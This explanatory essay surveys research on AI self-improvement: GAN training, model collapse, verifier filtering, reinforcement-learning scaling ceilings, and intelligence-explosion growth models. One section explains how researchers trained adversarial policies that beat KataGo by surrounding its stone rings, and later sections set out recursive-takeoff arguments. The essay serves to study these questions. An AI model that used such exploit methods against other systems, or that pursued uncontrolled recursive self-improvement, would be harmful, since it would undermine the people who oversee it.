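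They tested the combination on a dataset in which each image contains three handwritten digits, so there are 1,000 kinds of image to reproduce. With both penalties, networks trained with the standard objective produced 693 of the kinds, and those trained with the paired objective produced all 1,000. With a penalty on real images only, training failed under either objective. This is consistent with the proof by Mescheder and colleagues, because the proof applies near the equilibrium and a new network starts far from it.

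Once training was stable, Huang and colleagues could replace the old network designs that GANs had kept because they were known to work. They started from StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, and removed its many special techniques. In brief test runs on face photographs, this worsened the FID from 7.5 to 12.5. The new objective lowered it to 11.7, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.1. After full training, the final system reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

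R3GAN also compared well with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it in many steps and had replaced GANs as the most common kind of image generator. On small photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, R3GAN had an FID of 2.09 with one pass through its network per image, while a leading diffusion model scored 2.23 with 79 passes. But R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on larger versions of these photographs or on generating images from text.

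GANs are still useful where speed matters or where real data is scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate time-lapse images of embryos, for which researchers have few real examples. Developers also use discriminators as parts of other systems. In 2023, for example, Stability AI used one to train a diffusion model that could produce an image in a single step.

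R3GAN makes it harder to argue that GANs stop improving because adversarial training is inherently unstable. The instability was largely an engineering problem, which better designs reduced. But a stable GAN only gets closer to the optimum that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which is still a copy of the data's distribution. The progress from the first GANs to R3GAN came from people changing the objective, the penalties and the network design, and no GAN in this sequence produced its successor.

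### Generators that train on their own output

Another way to continue the loop would be to train a new generator on the old generator's images. People would then not need to collect more photographs. This is also happening by accident, because developers gather much of their training data from the internet, where AI-generated images and text are now common.

An ordinary GAN doesn't do this. Its discriminator keeps comparing generated images with real ones, so the generator's training signal always depends on real images. If a second GAN uses the first one's output as its real data, it is trained to reproduce that output, including any mistakes. According to the theory of Goodfellow and colleagues, an ideal second GAN would match the first one exactly, so the best possible outcome is no change.

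Rare features are especially easy to lose. Suppose 1% of the people in a collection of portraits wear an eyepatch, and the first generator reproduces this share exactly. If the second generator trains on 100 of its images, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows an eyepatch. In that case, neither the second generator nor any after it can learn to produce eyepatches. A larger sample makes this less likely in any one generation, but with many generations and many rare features, some may still be lost.

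In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) tested this on several kinds of image generator, including a GAN. They trained a first model on real images, generated a new dataset with it, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. At each generation, they measured image quality and how much of the real data's variety the generated images covered. They compared three ways of supplying training data.

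| Training data for each new generation | Result |
|---|---|
| Only images from earlier models | Quality or variety declines |
| Images from earlier models and a fixed set of real images | The decline comes later |
| Images from earlier models and new real images each time | No lasting decline if there are enough new images |

The damage was noticeable within a few generations. Alemohammad and colleagues named it Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD. Rice University's announcement of the research, *Breaking MAD*, explains the comparison with mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle.

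They also studied what happens when people favour the best-looking images, which a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls "cherry-picking". BigGAN can do this by drawing its random inputs from a narrower range than in training, which makes individual images look better but resemble one another more. Over several generations, this selection can keep quality up while variety disappears faster, so someone who looked only at individual images might think the loop was improving.

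The same problem occurs with text. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation of the model on text from the one before. The later generations lost the less common parts of the original data and began to produce text that the original model would almost never have written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture led to a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. The decline was much smaller when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles.

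### Whether real data or a verifier prevents the decline

Critics replied that these experiments often discard more real data than a developer would. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the first generation has some error from noise in its data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times as large. If the data accumulates, the second generation adds 1/4 of the first error, the third adds 1/9, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error. Experiments with language and image models showed a similar contrast.

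This is a strong reply to the prediction that AI models will inevitably degrade as the internet fills with their output. It is less useful to anyone who wants the loop to improve the models, because an error that stays below 1.64 times its initial value can still be larger than it was at the start. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the decline, where performance settles at some level below that of the first model, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. By this definition, keeping the old data mitigates the decline.

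Filtering a model's answers with a verifier can also improve the next model. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of the filtered answers are right. If the next model learns to answer like the filtered set, it will be better than the model that produced the answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline in two tasks, one in mathematics and one in news summarisation.

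The improvement comes from the verifier's information about which answers are right. With a verifier that accepted answers at random, 60% of the filtered answers would still be right. A verifier can also make some errors more common. If it accepts a particular wrong answer every time and rejects all the others, that answer makes up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original. For this reason, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* counts a verifier as information from outside the loop. Its 2024 review of earlier work found no closed loop that fully prevented the decline without outside knowledge.

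They then proposed a method that comes closer. It trains a second version of a diffusion model on the first version's output, which exaggerates the first version's mistakes. When the first version generates new images, it steers away from what the second would produce. This improved the FID on two standard datasets without any new real images, and repeated rounds did not cause the usual decline. So a generator can get more out of the data it already has by training on its own output. It still can't improve beyond the distribution of the original real images, because that is what the method aims to match.

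### Combining GANs with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce better data as the agent improves, so some researchers have hoped to remove the limit on how far a GAN can improve by combining the two methods. *Self-Improving Generative Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) replaces the real data with behaviour better than the agent's current behaviour. The method repeats three steps.

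1. A policy network proposes how to act, and a second network estimates how good each situation is.
2. A separate algorithm, which they call the policy improvement operator, uses these proposals and estimates to find a better policy.
3. A GAN trains the policy network to imitate the better policy. The network acts as the generator, and a discriminator tries to tell its actions from the improved ones.

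The operator can be any algorithm that returns a better policy than it receives. Liu and colleagues tried a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, a gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and a method that tries many random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score best.

Liu and colleagues derive the same formula for the best discriminator as Goodfellow and colleagues did, but with the operator's improved policy in place of the real data. At the optimum, the network's behaviour matches the operator's output, so the GAN is trained only to copy the operator. The next round can go further only because the operator then starts from a better policy.

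Liu and colleagues first tested the tree-search version on Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, on an 8×8 board. After 100 games of self-play, the program won 3 games, drew 1 and lost 6 against a plain tree search that ran 1,000 simulations per move. After 3,050 games, it won 9 and drew 1 against a plain tree search that ran 4,000, although its own search ran only 400. The program improved by learning from its own search, as AlphaGo Zero did, but on a much smaller scale.

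The GAN did help when Liu and colleagues tested the full method in a simple strategy game against a version that imitated the operator without a discriminator. The full method won 60.2% of the games between the two and did better against four other opponents, by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Better imitation can help an agent learn more from each round of search, which may matter a good deal in practice, but it doesn't produce the better policy that the agent imitates.

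The choice of operator had a much larger effect. On the Atari game Breakout, the method scored 637 with tree search and 17 with random changes to the weights. On Kangaroo, it scored 1,677 with tree search and 9,759 with random changes. All four cases used the GAN. At least one of the three versions beat all the standard methods in 16 of the 20 games, but no operator was best in every game. Liu and colleagues left choosing one automatically to future work.

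Liu and colleagues also proved that their procedure reaches an optimal policy if the task has a finite number of situations and actions and the operator finds an improvement whenever one exists. This guarantee is useful, but improvement stops once the policy is optimal, as it would if the agent played Gomoku perfectly. People also supply the task, its rules and the objective. Liu and colleagues say that their method doesn't use the reward directly, which is true of the GAN, but the operator needs some measure of success to tell which policy is better.

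*Model-based actor-critic* (Dargazany, 2020) makes a much bolder claim in its subtitle, which presents GANs plus deep reinforcement learning as a route to artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The argument starts from a similarity between GANs and the many reinforcement learning agents that consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly looks a lot like training a generator to produce outputs that a discriminator classifies as real.

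Dargazany explains that Pfau and Vinyals made the comparison precise in 2016 by describing a setup that, with a few adjustments, is a GAN. An agent's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows the critic either this image or a real one, chosen at random, and gives a reward of 1 whenever it shows the real one.

In this comparison, the generator is an agent that can't affect the reward or what the environment shows next. However good its images become, the real ones stay the same. AlphaGo Zero got new positions to learn from as it improved, but a GAN has no equivalent, which is a large part of why its improvement has a limit.

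Dargazany's design keeps an ordinary actor and critic and adds a GAN that learns how the environment behaves. The generator predicts what will happen after an action, and the discriminator tries to tell predictions from real outcomes. The agent can then practise partly on predictions, which might save many trials on a real robot. But the GAN only learns to imitate the environment, so even a perfect GAN would be only an accurate simulator.

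The paper reports results for one task, in which a simulated arm with two joints has to keep its hand at a moving target. The agent solved it in about 500 attempts with one arm and about 175 with twenty arms practising at once. Dargazany describes the performance as similar to that of the same kind of agent without the GAN, so the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that the simulator's designers wrote. The result is almost no evidence about general intelligence, because it covers a single task that the simpler method also solves.

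One of Dargazany's proposals for future work is to give the agent a picture of the goal, such as a tidy table, so that people don't have to write a reward for each task. The discriminator would score how closely the current scene matched the picture. This could make robots much easier to train, because providing a picture often takes less effort than writing a formula. But someone would still have to provide the picture, and the score would stop driving improvement once the scene matched it perfectly.

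## The case that self-improvement without outside input levels off

The second view is that a system without outside input may keep changing for as long as it runs, but soon stops getting better. Outside input includes photographs, measurements, proof checkers and the rules of a game, because the system that learns from them can't change them to suit itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on recursive self-improvement, concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates" and that models' checks on their own work are fragile. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim argue that training a model to reproduce its own output gives it no direction in which to improve.

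Zenil and colleagues object to loops in which one model supplies the training examples, the evidence and the judgement of what counts as better. They accept that an automated scientist could run with very little human help and still learn from its experiments.

### The information argument

Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 8 at random and tells you only whether it is above 4. Finding the number takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits of information, and you have one. No amount of thought will produce the other two. The general form of this is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X is something in the world, Y is the data about it, and a learner computes Z from Y alone, then

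I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, on average. A model that trains only on an earlier model's text is in the position of Z. It can't end up with more information about the world than the earlier model had.

The usual training objective for language models leads to a similar result. If a new model R trains on the output of an old model Q, its expected loss is

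H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term measures how unpredictable Q's output is, and R can't affect it. The second measures how much R differs from Q, and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible R is therefore a copy of Q, just as a second GAN trained on the first one's images can at best match the first.

Zenil and colleagues also calculated how much outside data it takes to correct an error. In their model, each generation mixes the previous generation's distribution with the real one. If the real data's share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of its initial size, and approaches zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size. So a loop may need very little outside data in any one round, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit.

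AlphaGo Zero looks like a counterexample, since it generated all its own games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, and by the standard measures of information the trained network contains hardly anything beyond them, yet it plays at a superhuman level.

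They say this is because the standard measures assume a learner with unlimited computing power. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so such a learner would have nothing left to learn. A real program has to do the computation, and training stores some of the results in its weights.

Zenil and colleagues agree, and their example shows how this fits with the theorem. Suppose one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a coin. The boxes fully determine where the coin is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has opened no boxes knows 0 of those bits, and someone who has opened 512 knows 5.5 on average. Opening boxes adds no information to what they contain, but it makes that information usable.

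Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and the curve's final level. They point to Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. None of the rules is about moving shapes, but shapes appear and travel across the grid. A learner without enough computing power to simulate every cell does better to learn how the shapes behave, so it can end up with more structure than the short program that produced its data contains. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

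The information argument therefore rules out a closed loop learning facts that its data and rules don't determine, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of improvement. A model whose training data ends in 2020 can become much better at mathematics by working through problems, but it can't work out who won a football match in 2024.

A system that improves itself also needs a way to tell which of its versions is better. In Go, the rules determine this and the program can't change them, so Zenil and colleagues don't consider self-play a closed loop. They see a harder problem for a system meant to improve at everything, because its standard of success may have to improve too. If the system revises that standard itself, a rising score may show only that its answers match its own judgments more often.

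### Producing answers and checking them

For language models, the reply about computation usually relies on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Checking a finished Sudoku, for example, takes far less time than solving the puzzle. A model that is better at checking answers than producing them can therefore check its own answers and train on the ones it accepts.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that a model can't create information it doesn't have, and describe the process as extracting "hidden knowledge". In the simplest version, the model scores an answer by how probable it finds the whole text. Calculating that probability is easy, but finding the most probable answer can take an impractical amount of computation, because language models write one small piece of text at a time. When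 the researchers drew 50 answers per question and kept the most probable, accuracy on their six tasks was often higher than when the model always chose the most probable next piece. Training on the selected answers then built some of this gain into the weights, much as AlphaGo Zero's training did with the results of its search.

But the original model has to produce good answers often enough for the filter to find them. If only one answer in a billion is right, a sample of 50 will almost certainly contain none. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that a form of reinforcement learning can get around this by deliberately exploring unlikely answers.

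Whether the process can continue for many rounds depends on the checker's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. A new model that learns to answer exactly like the accepted set will be right 75% of the time. The table shows what happens next in two extreme cases.

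| Round of training | Checker makes fresh mistakes each time | Checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |

If the checker makes fresh mistakes each round, it catches 80% of the remaining wrong answers every time. If its verdicts are fixed, the new model writes only answers that the checker has already passed, so the filter removes nothing and progress stops. Real checkers are probably somewhere in between. A model that slips when adding up a column may get it right on the next attempt, but a model that has learned the wrong formula will approve the same error every time.

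Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's own checking helps. They sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families and had each model check its own answers. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example, the gap is 35 points in the first round and, with fixed verdicts, zero in the second.

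Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems with four models from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family, which had 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four. The models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were failing to recognise rare correct answers and settling on wrong ones. Some of the apparent progress came from the two smaller models learning to write their answers in the format that the test required, rather than from better mathematics.

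The gap also varied greatly between tasks. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was below one point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know the capital of Australia can't tell whether "Sydney" is correct. The same model solved about 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it accepted were right. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on these puzzles, even though the solutions are easy to check in principle.

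These limits aren't fixed. Larger models were better at checking a given model's answers. On mathematics, the gap also grew with the computing power used to train the model, once Song and colleagues adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. More recent models still show the same flattening. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two mathematics models that trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller one had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on a set of mathematics tests, and the larger one from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made them worse, probably because labelling errors had built up.

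Across the wider literature, Chen and colleagues found that systems improve themselves more when they have a stronger verifier. Formal proof checkers are the strongest, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work is the weakest. They also found that by 2026 almost every new system for correcting a model's output used an outside signal, such as running the code or searching for a source. They call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability."

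### Schaul's conditions for a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks what a closed system would need to keep improving, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He imagines an agent inside a system that takes in nothing from the world. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance but can't pass that judgement back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward or an automatic critic. Schaul gives three conditions for this to work.

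1. Feedback. The internal score has to be informative enough to learn from, and it has to keep agreeing with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that scores badly, but it can't correct a bad score.
2. Coverage. The agent has to keep producing experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about. A reward for a brilliant solution is useless if the agent never tries anything like it.
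3. Scale. The system needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul expects this to be a temporary problem if both keep growing.

His main example is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent writes proofs, a checker verifies them, and the agent gets a reward for each new theorem it proves from a list. It can also invent intermediate results and store them for later. Over time it might build up enough mathematics to prove the hypothesis, with no new information from outside.

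Zenil and colleagues would not call this system closed, because the proof checker is independent of the agent, whereas Schaul counts the checker as part of the system. They disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both hold that improvement depends on a standard the agent can't alter. Schaul also accepts that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem.

Schaul thought that no training method in use in 2024 met the feedback condition for language in general. Predicting the next word can't take a model beyond its data, and human ratings come from outside the system. A network trained to imitate those ratings can be part of the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Schaul's solution is to have the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A separate critic would decide which games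 were worth playing. This critic could wait to see whether a game had helped, which may be easier than writing a single score for everything.

The proposal reduces the feedback problem but doesn't remove it. Schaul concedes that if the agent also invents the games, the choice between them has no well-defined feedback. He also expects the builders of a real superhuman system would keep checking it and would probably intervene during training. His paper supports the claim that a closed system could improve for a very long time under the right conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to create those conditions outside fields such as mathematics.

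### Where reinforcement learning on language models flattens

Improvement can also level off when the feedback is reliable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In most of their experiments, they trained a language model with 8 billion weights on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, holding back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and they recorded its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

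They found that the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as the computing power C increased:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power needed to achieve half of the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Their best method had a ceiling of 0.61 ± 0.02.

For an illustration, suppose the model starts at 21% and reaches half of its total gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 2.

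| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 53% |
| 8,000 | 58.6% |
| 16,000 | 60.4% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours adds 12 points, while going from 16,000 to 32,000 takes sixteen times as many additional hours and adds about half a point. Each late doubling adds roughly a quarter as much as the one before.

The formula predicted real curves well enough to be useful. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve stayed close to the prediction for the next 50,000.

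However, changing the training method or the model can move the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and a bigger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Several other popular techniques mostly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. These results are good evidence that parameter-level improvement levels off under a fixed procedure, but weaker evidence of a limit on improvement in general, since people kept finding changes that raised the ceiling. They also don't cover systems that write new problems as they improve, because the model trained on the same problems repeatedly.

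The formula also has a ceiling built in, so a good fit doesn't prove that performance has a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power. The formulas were often almost indistinguishable over those first steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened.

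Even without a ceiling, each further gain of this kind takes more computing power than the last. If each doubling of computing power adds 2 points, gaining 10 points takes 32 times as much. Improvement would continue only as long as someone could keep supplying the additional computing power.

### Whether training adds new abilities

A rising pass rate doesn't show whether a model has learned something new or only uses what it knew more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, both before reinforcement learning (the base models) and after it. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with a large number of attempts, the base models solved more of the problems at least once.

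Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 40%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already produce.

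In response, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training did produce solutions the base model could not reach. According to Khatri and colleagues, the experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours. It also needed several techniques to keep training stable.

Cheng and colleagues found that training can either lower or raise a model's success rate when it gets many attempts at a problem. They trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, as Yue had found, training improved performance with one attempt but worsened it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to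 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to its training reversed the direction of the change on one set of programming tests.

They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one case, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a list, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

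This still doesn't show whether the strategies were new. A base model that uses a strategy once in 10,000 attempts probably won't use it in 16 attempts. If training makes that strategy ten times as common, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues proved that such changes in frequency can increase the number of problems solved without adding any strategy.

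For someone who wants a working program, the difference may not matter much, since a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is nearly useless without a good checker. It matters more for how long improvement can continue, because a loop that only favours existing strategies will run out of them. Reinforcement learning isn't always limited in this way. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, and its first network had practically no chance of playing a whole game at professional level. It reached that level because each small improvement made the next one reachable.

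### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Some limits come from the network itself. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*), Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. In one experiment, each task was to tell apart photographs of a different pair of object types. Networks with standard training handled the early tasks well but gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a much simpler, shallow network. Forgetting does not explain the decline, because each test covered the task that the network had just practised.

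Reinforcement learning had the same problem. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while periodically changing the friction of the ground. A standard algorithm did well at first, but its performance declined as the changes continued. Over long training, many of a network's units stop responding to their inputs and some weights become very large, which makes it harder for gradient descent to improve the network.

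Continual backpropagation counters loss of plasticity by regularly giving fresh random weights to a small share of the least useful units. Networks with this change kept learning throughout the experiments. Loss of plasticity is therefore a serious problem for agents meant to learn from one long stream of experience, but not a general barrier to self-improvement, because the networks needed only added randomness, which a computer can supply without new information about the world. However, people had to find the problem and change the learning rule.

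### Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also leave serious weaknesses that don't show up in a program's rating. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

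It won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

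KataGo's feedback was exact because the rules always determined the winner, but its training seems to have failed to meet Schaul's second condition, coverage. Both sides in self-play share the same weaknesses, so a player that misjudges these rings rarely meets an opponent that can exploit the error. More self-play may therefore do little to correct it.

Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the trick to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated program in 91% of games. The researchers then trained a program against a series of attackers, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. Against a program with a different network design, an attacker won 78%. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring strategy.

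These programs are still far stronger than people in ordinary games, so the defeats don't undo the achievements of self-play. The attackers also learned through reinforcement learning, so the defeats don't show that the programs needed more human knowledge of Go. But KataGo's own training did not produce such an attacker. People who suspected a weakness had to set up a separate training run to look for it.

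## The argument for a point at which improvement sustains itself

In the third view of where these loops lead, a system could find and fix such weaknesses itself. If it did this work better than people, it might build a successor that was even better at building successors, and the pace of improvement would no longer depend on how many researchers a company could hire.

### From Good to Bostrom

The argument goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, from 1965. It has four steps.

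1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Good called such a machine ultraintelligent.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps give a good reason to expect at least one improvement. People designed this machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better one. But the fourth step needs improvements to keep coming and stay large. With a gain ratio of 0.5, for example, progress would soon level off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. The explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if some part of the process can't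 keep up with the rest.

Yudkowsky tried to make this missing step precise. He proposed that each side of the debate write down a return-on-investment curve and then say which curves are inconsistent with history. Such a curve shows how much ability a given amount of work on the system adds. He looked for evidence in human evolution, the progress of chess programs, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

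Moore's law shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. The people who designed the chips thought at the same speed throughout. Suppose instead that the designers had been programs running on their own chips, and that each doubling of speed took two years of thinking at the original speed. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and all the doublings would fit within four years. A history of steady progress could therefore be evidence that progress will be very fast once the designers themselves speed up. But this inference holds only if later doublings don't need much more thinking than earlier ones.

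In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort put into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. If people contribute 100 units of effort, the system reaches crossover when it contributes more than 100 itself. From then on, most of the effort comes from the system and increases as the system becomes more capable.

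*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to this part of the book, lists the premises needed to get from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years. The main ones are that effort rises with the system's ability and that recalcitrance doesn't grow much. The conclusion depends heavily on the second premise. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's ability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises as fast as ability, the system gains the same amount each year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, the yearly gains shrink, even though the system is improving without people.

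Passing crossover is therefore not the same as reaching a point where improvement sustains itself. The reading guide also includes a critical assessment that the chapter's case for a fast transition is weak. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the main reasons to expect low recalcitrance are that a system might quickly take over spare computers and absorb existing written knowledge. Each is a one-time gain, and developers may already have used up much of both.

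### Why self-play and GANs are not examples

Good's argument depends on a system getting better at the work that produces better systems. AlphaGo Zero got better only at Go, and a GAN gets better only at matching its training data. Neither gets better at designing neural networks or training objectives.

The argument is about improvement from one system to its successor, and what a system can do matters more than how it was trained. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write programs and run experiments. Such a model could take part in Good's loop if it did research on its own replacement. Even though reinforcement learning had trained the model, we could infer very little about the speed of its research from how fast Go programs improve through self-play.

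### The growth model

The version of the argument most researchers now discuss treats AI research like any other industry with diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research and hold the stock of computer chips fixed, so all further progress has to come from better software.

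The example that introduces the model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The table shows three ways this might continue.

| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

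In every row, research gets harder, so each doubling needs more papers than the last. The number of AI researchers also doubles each time, so the next doubling comes faster if it needs less than twice as many papers, and slower if it needs more. In the last row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all of them together would fit within eight months.

Outside this example, the model needs only one number, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In suitable units,

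A = Rʳ

where A is the quality of the software and R is all the research done so far. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Once AI does all the research, the speed of research is proportional to A, which has just doubled. Each doubling of A therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. This is about 1.35 for r = 0.7, exactly 1 for r = 1, and about 0.85 for r = 1.3. Suppose the first doubling takes four months.

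| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 58 months | 18 years | 366 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.3 | 3.4 months | 0.9 months | 22 months | 26 months |

With r = 0.7, the model puts no limit on the number of doublings, but progress keeps slowing down, so it isn't self-sustaining in the sense of keeping its pace. With r = 1, the pace stays constant with no human effort. With r = 1.3, progress accelerates, and all the doublings, however many there are, would fit within about 27 months. People who say that AI "keeps improving itself" could mean any of the three, and we can't tell which one we are in just from evidence that gains continue.

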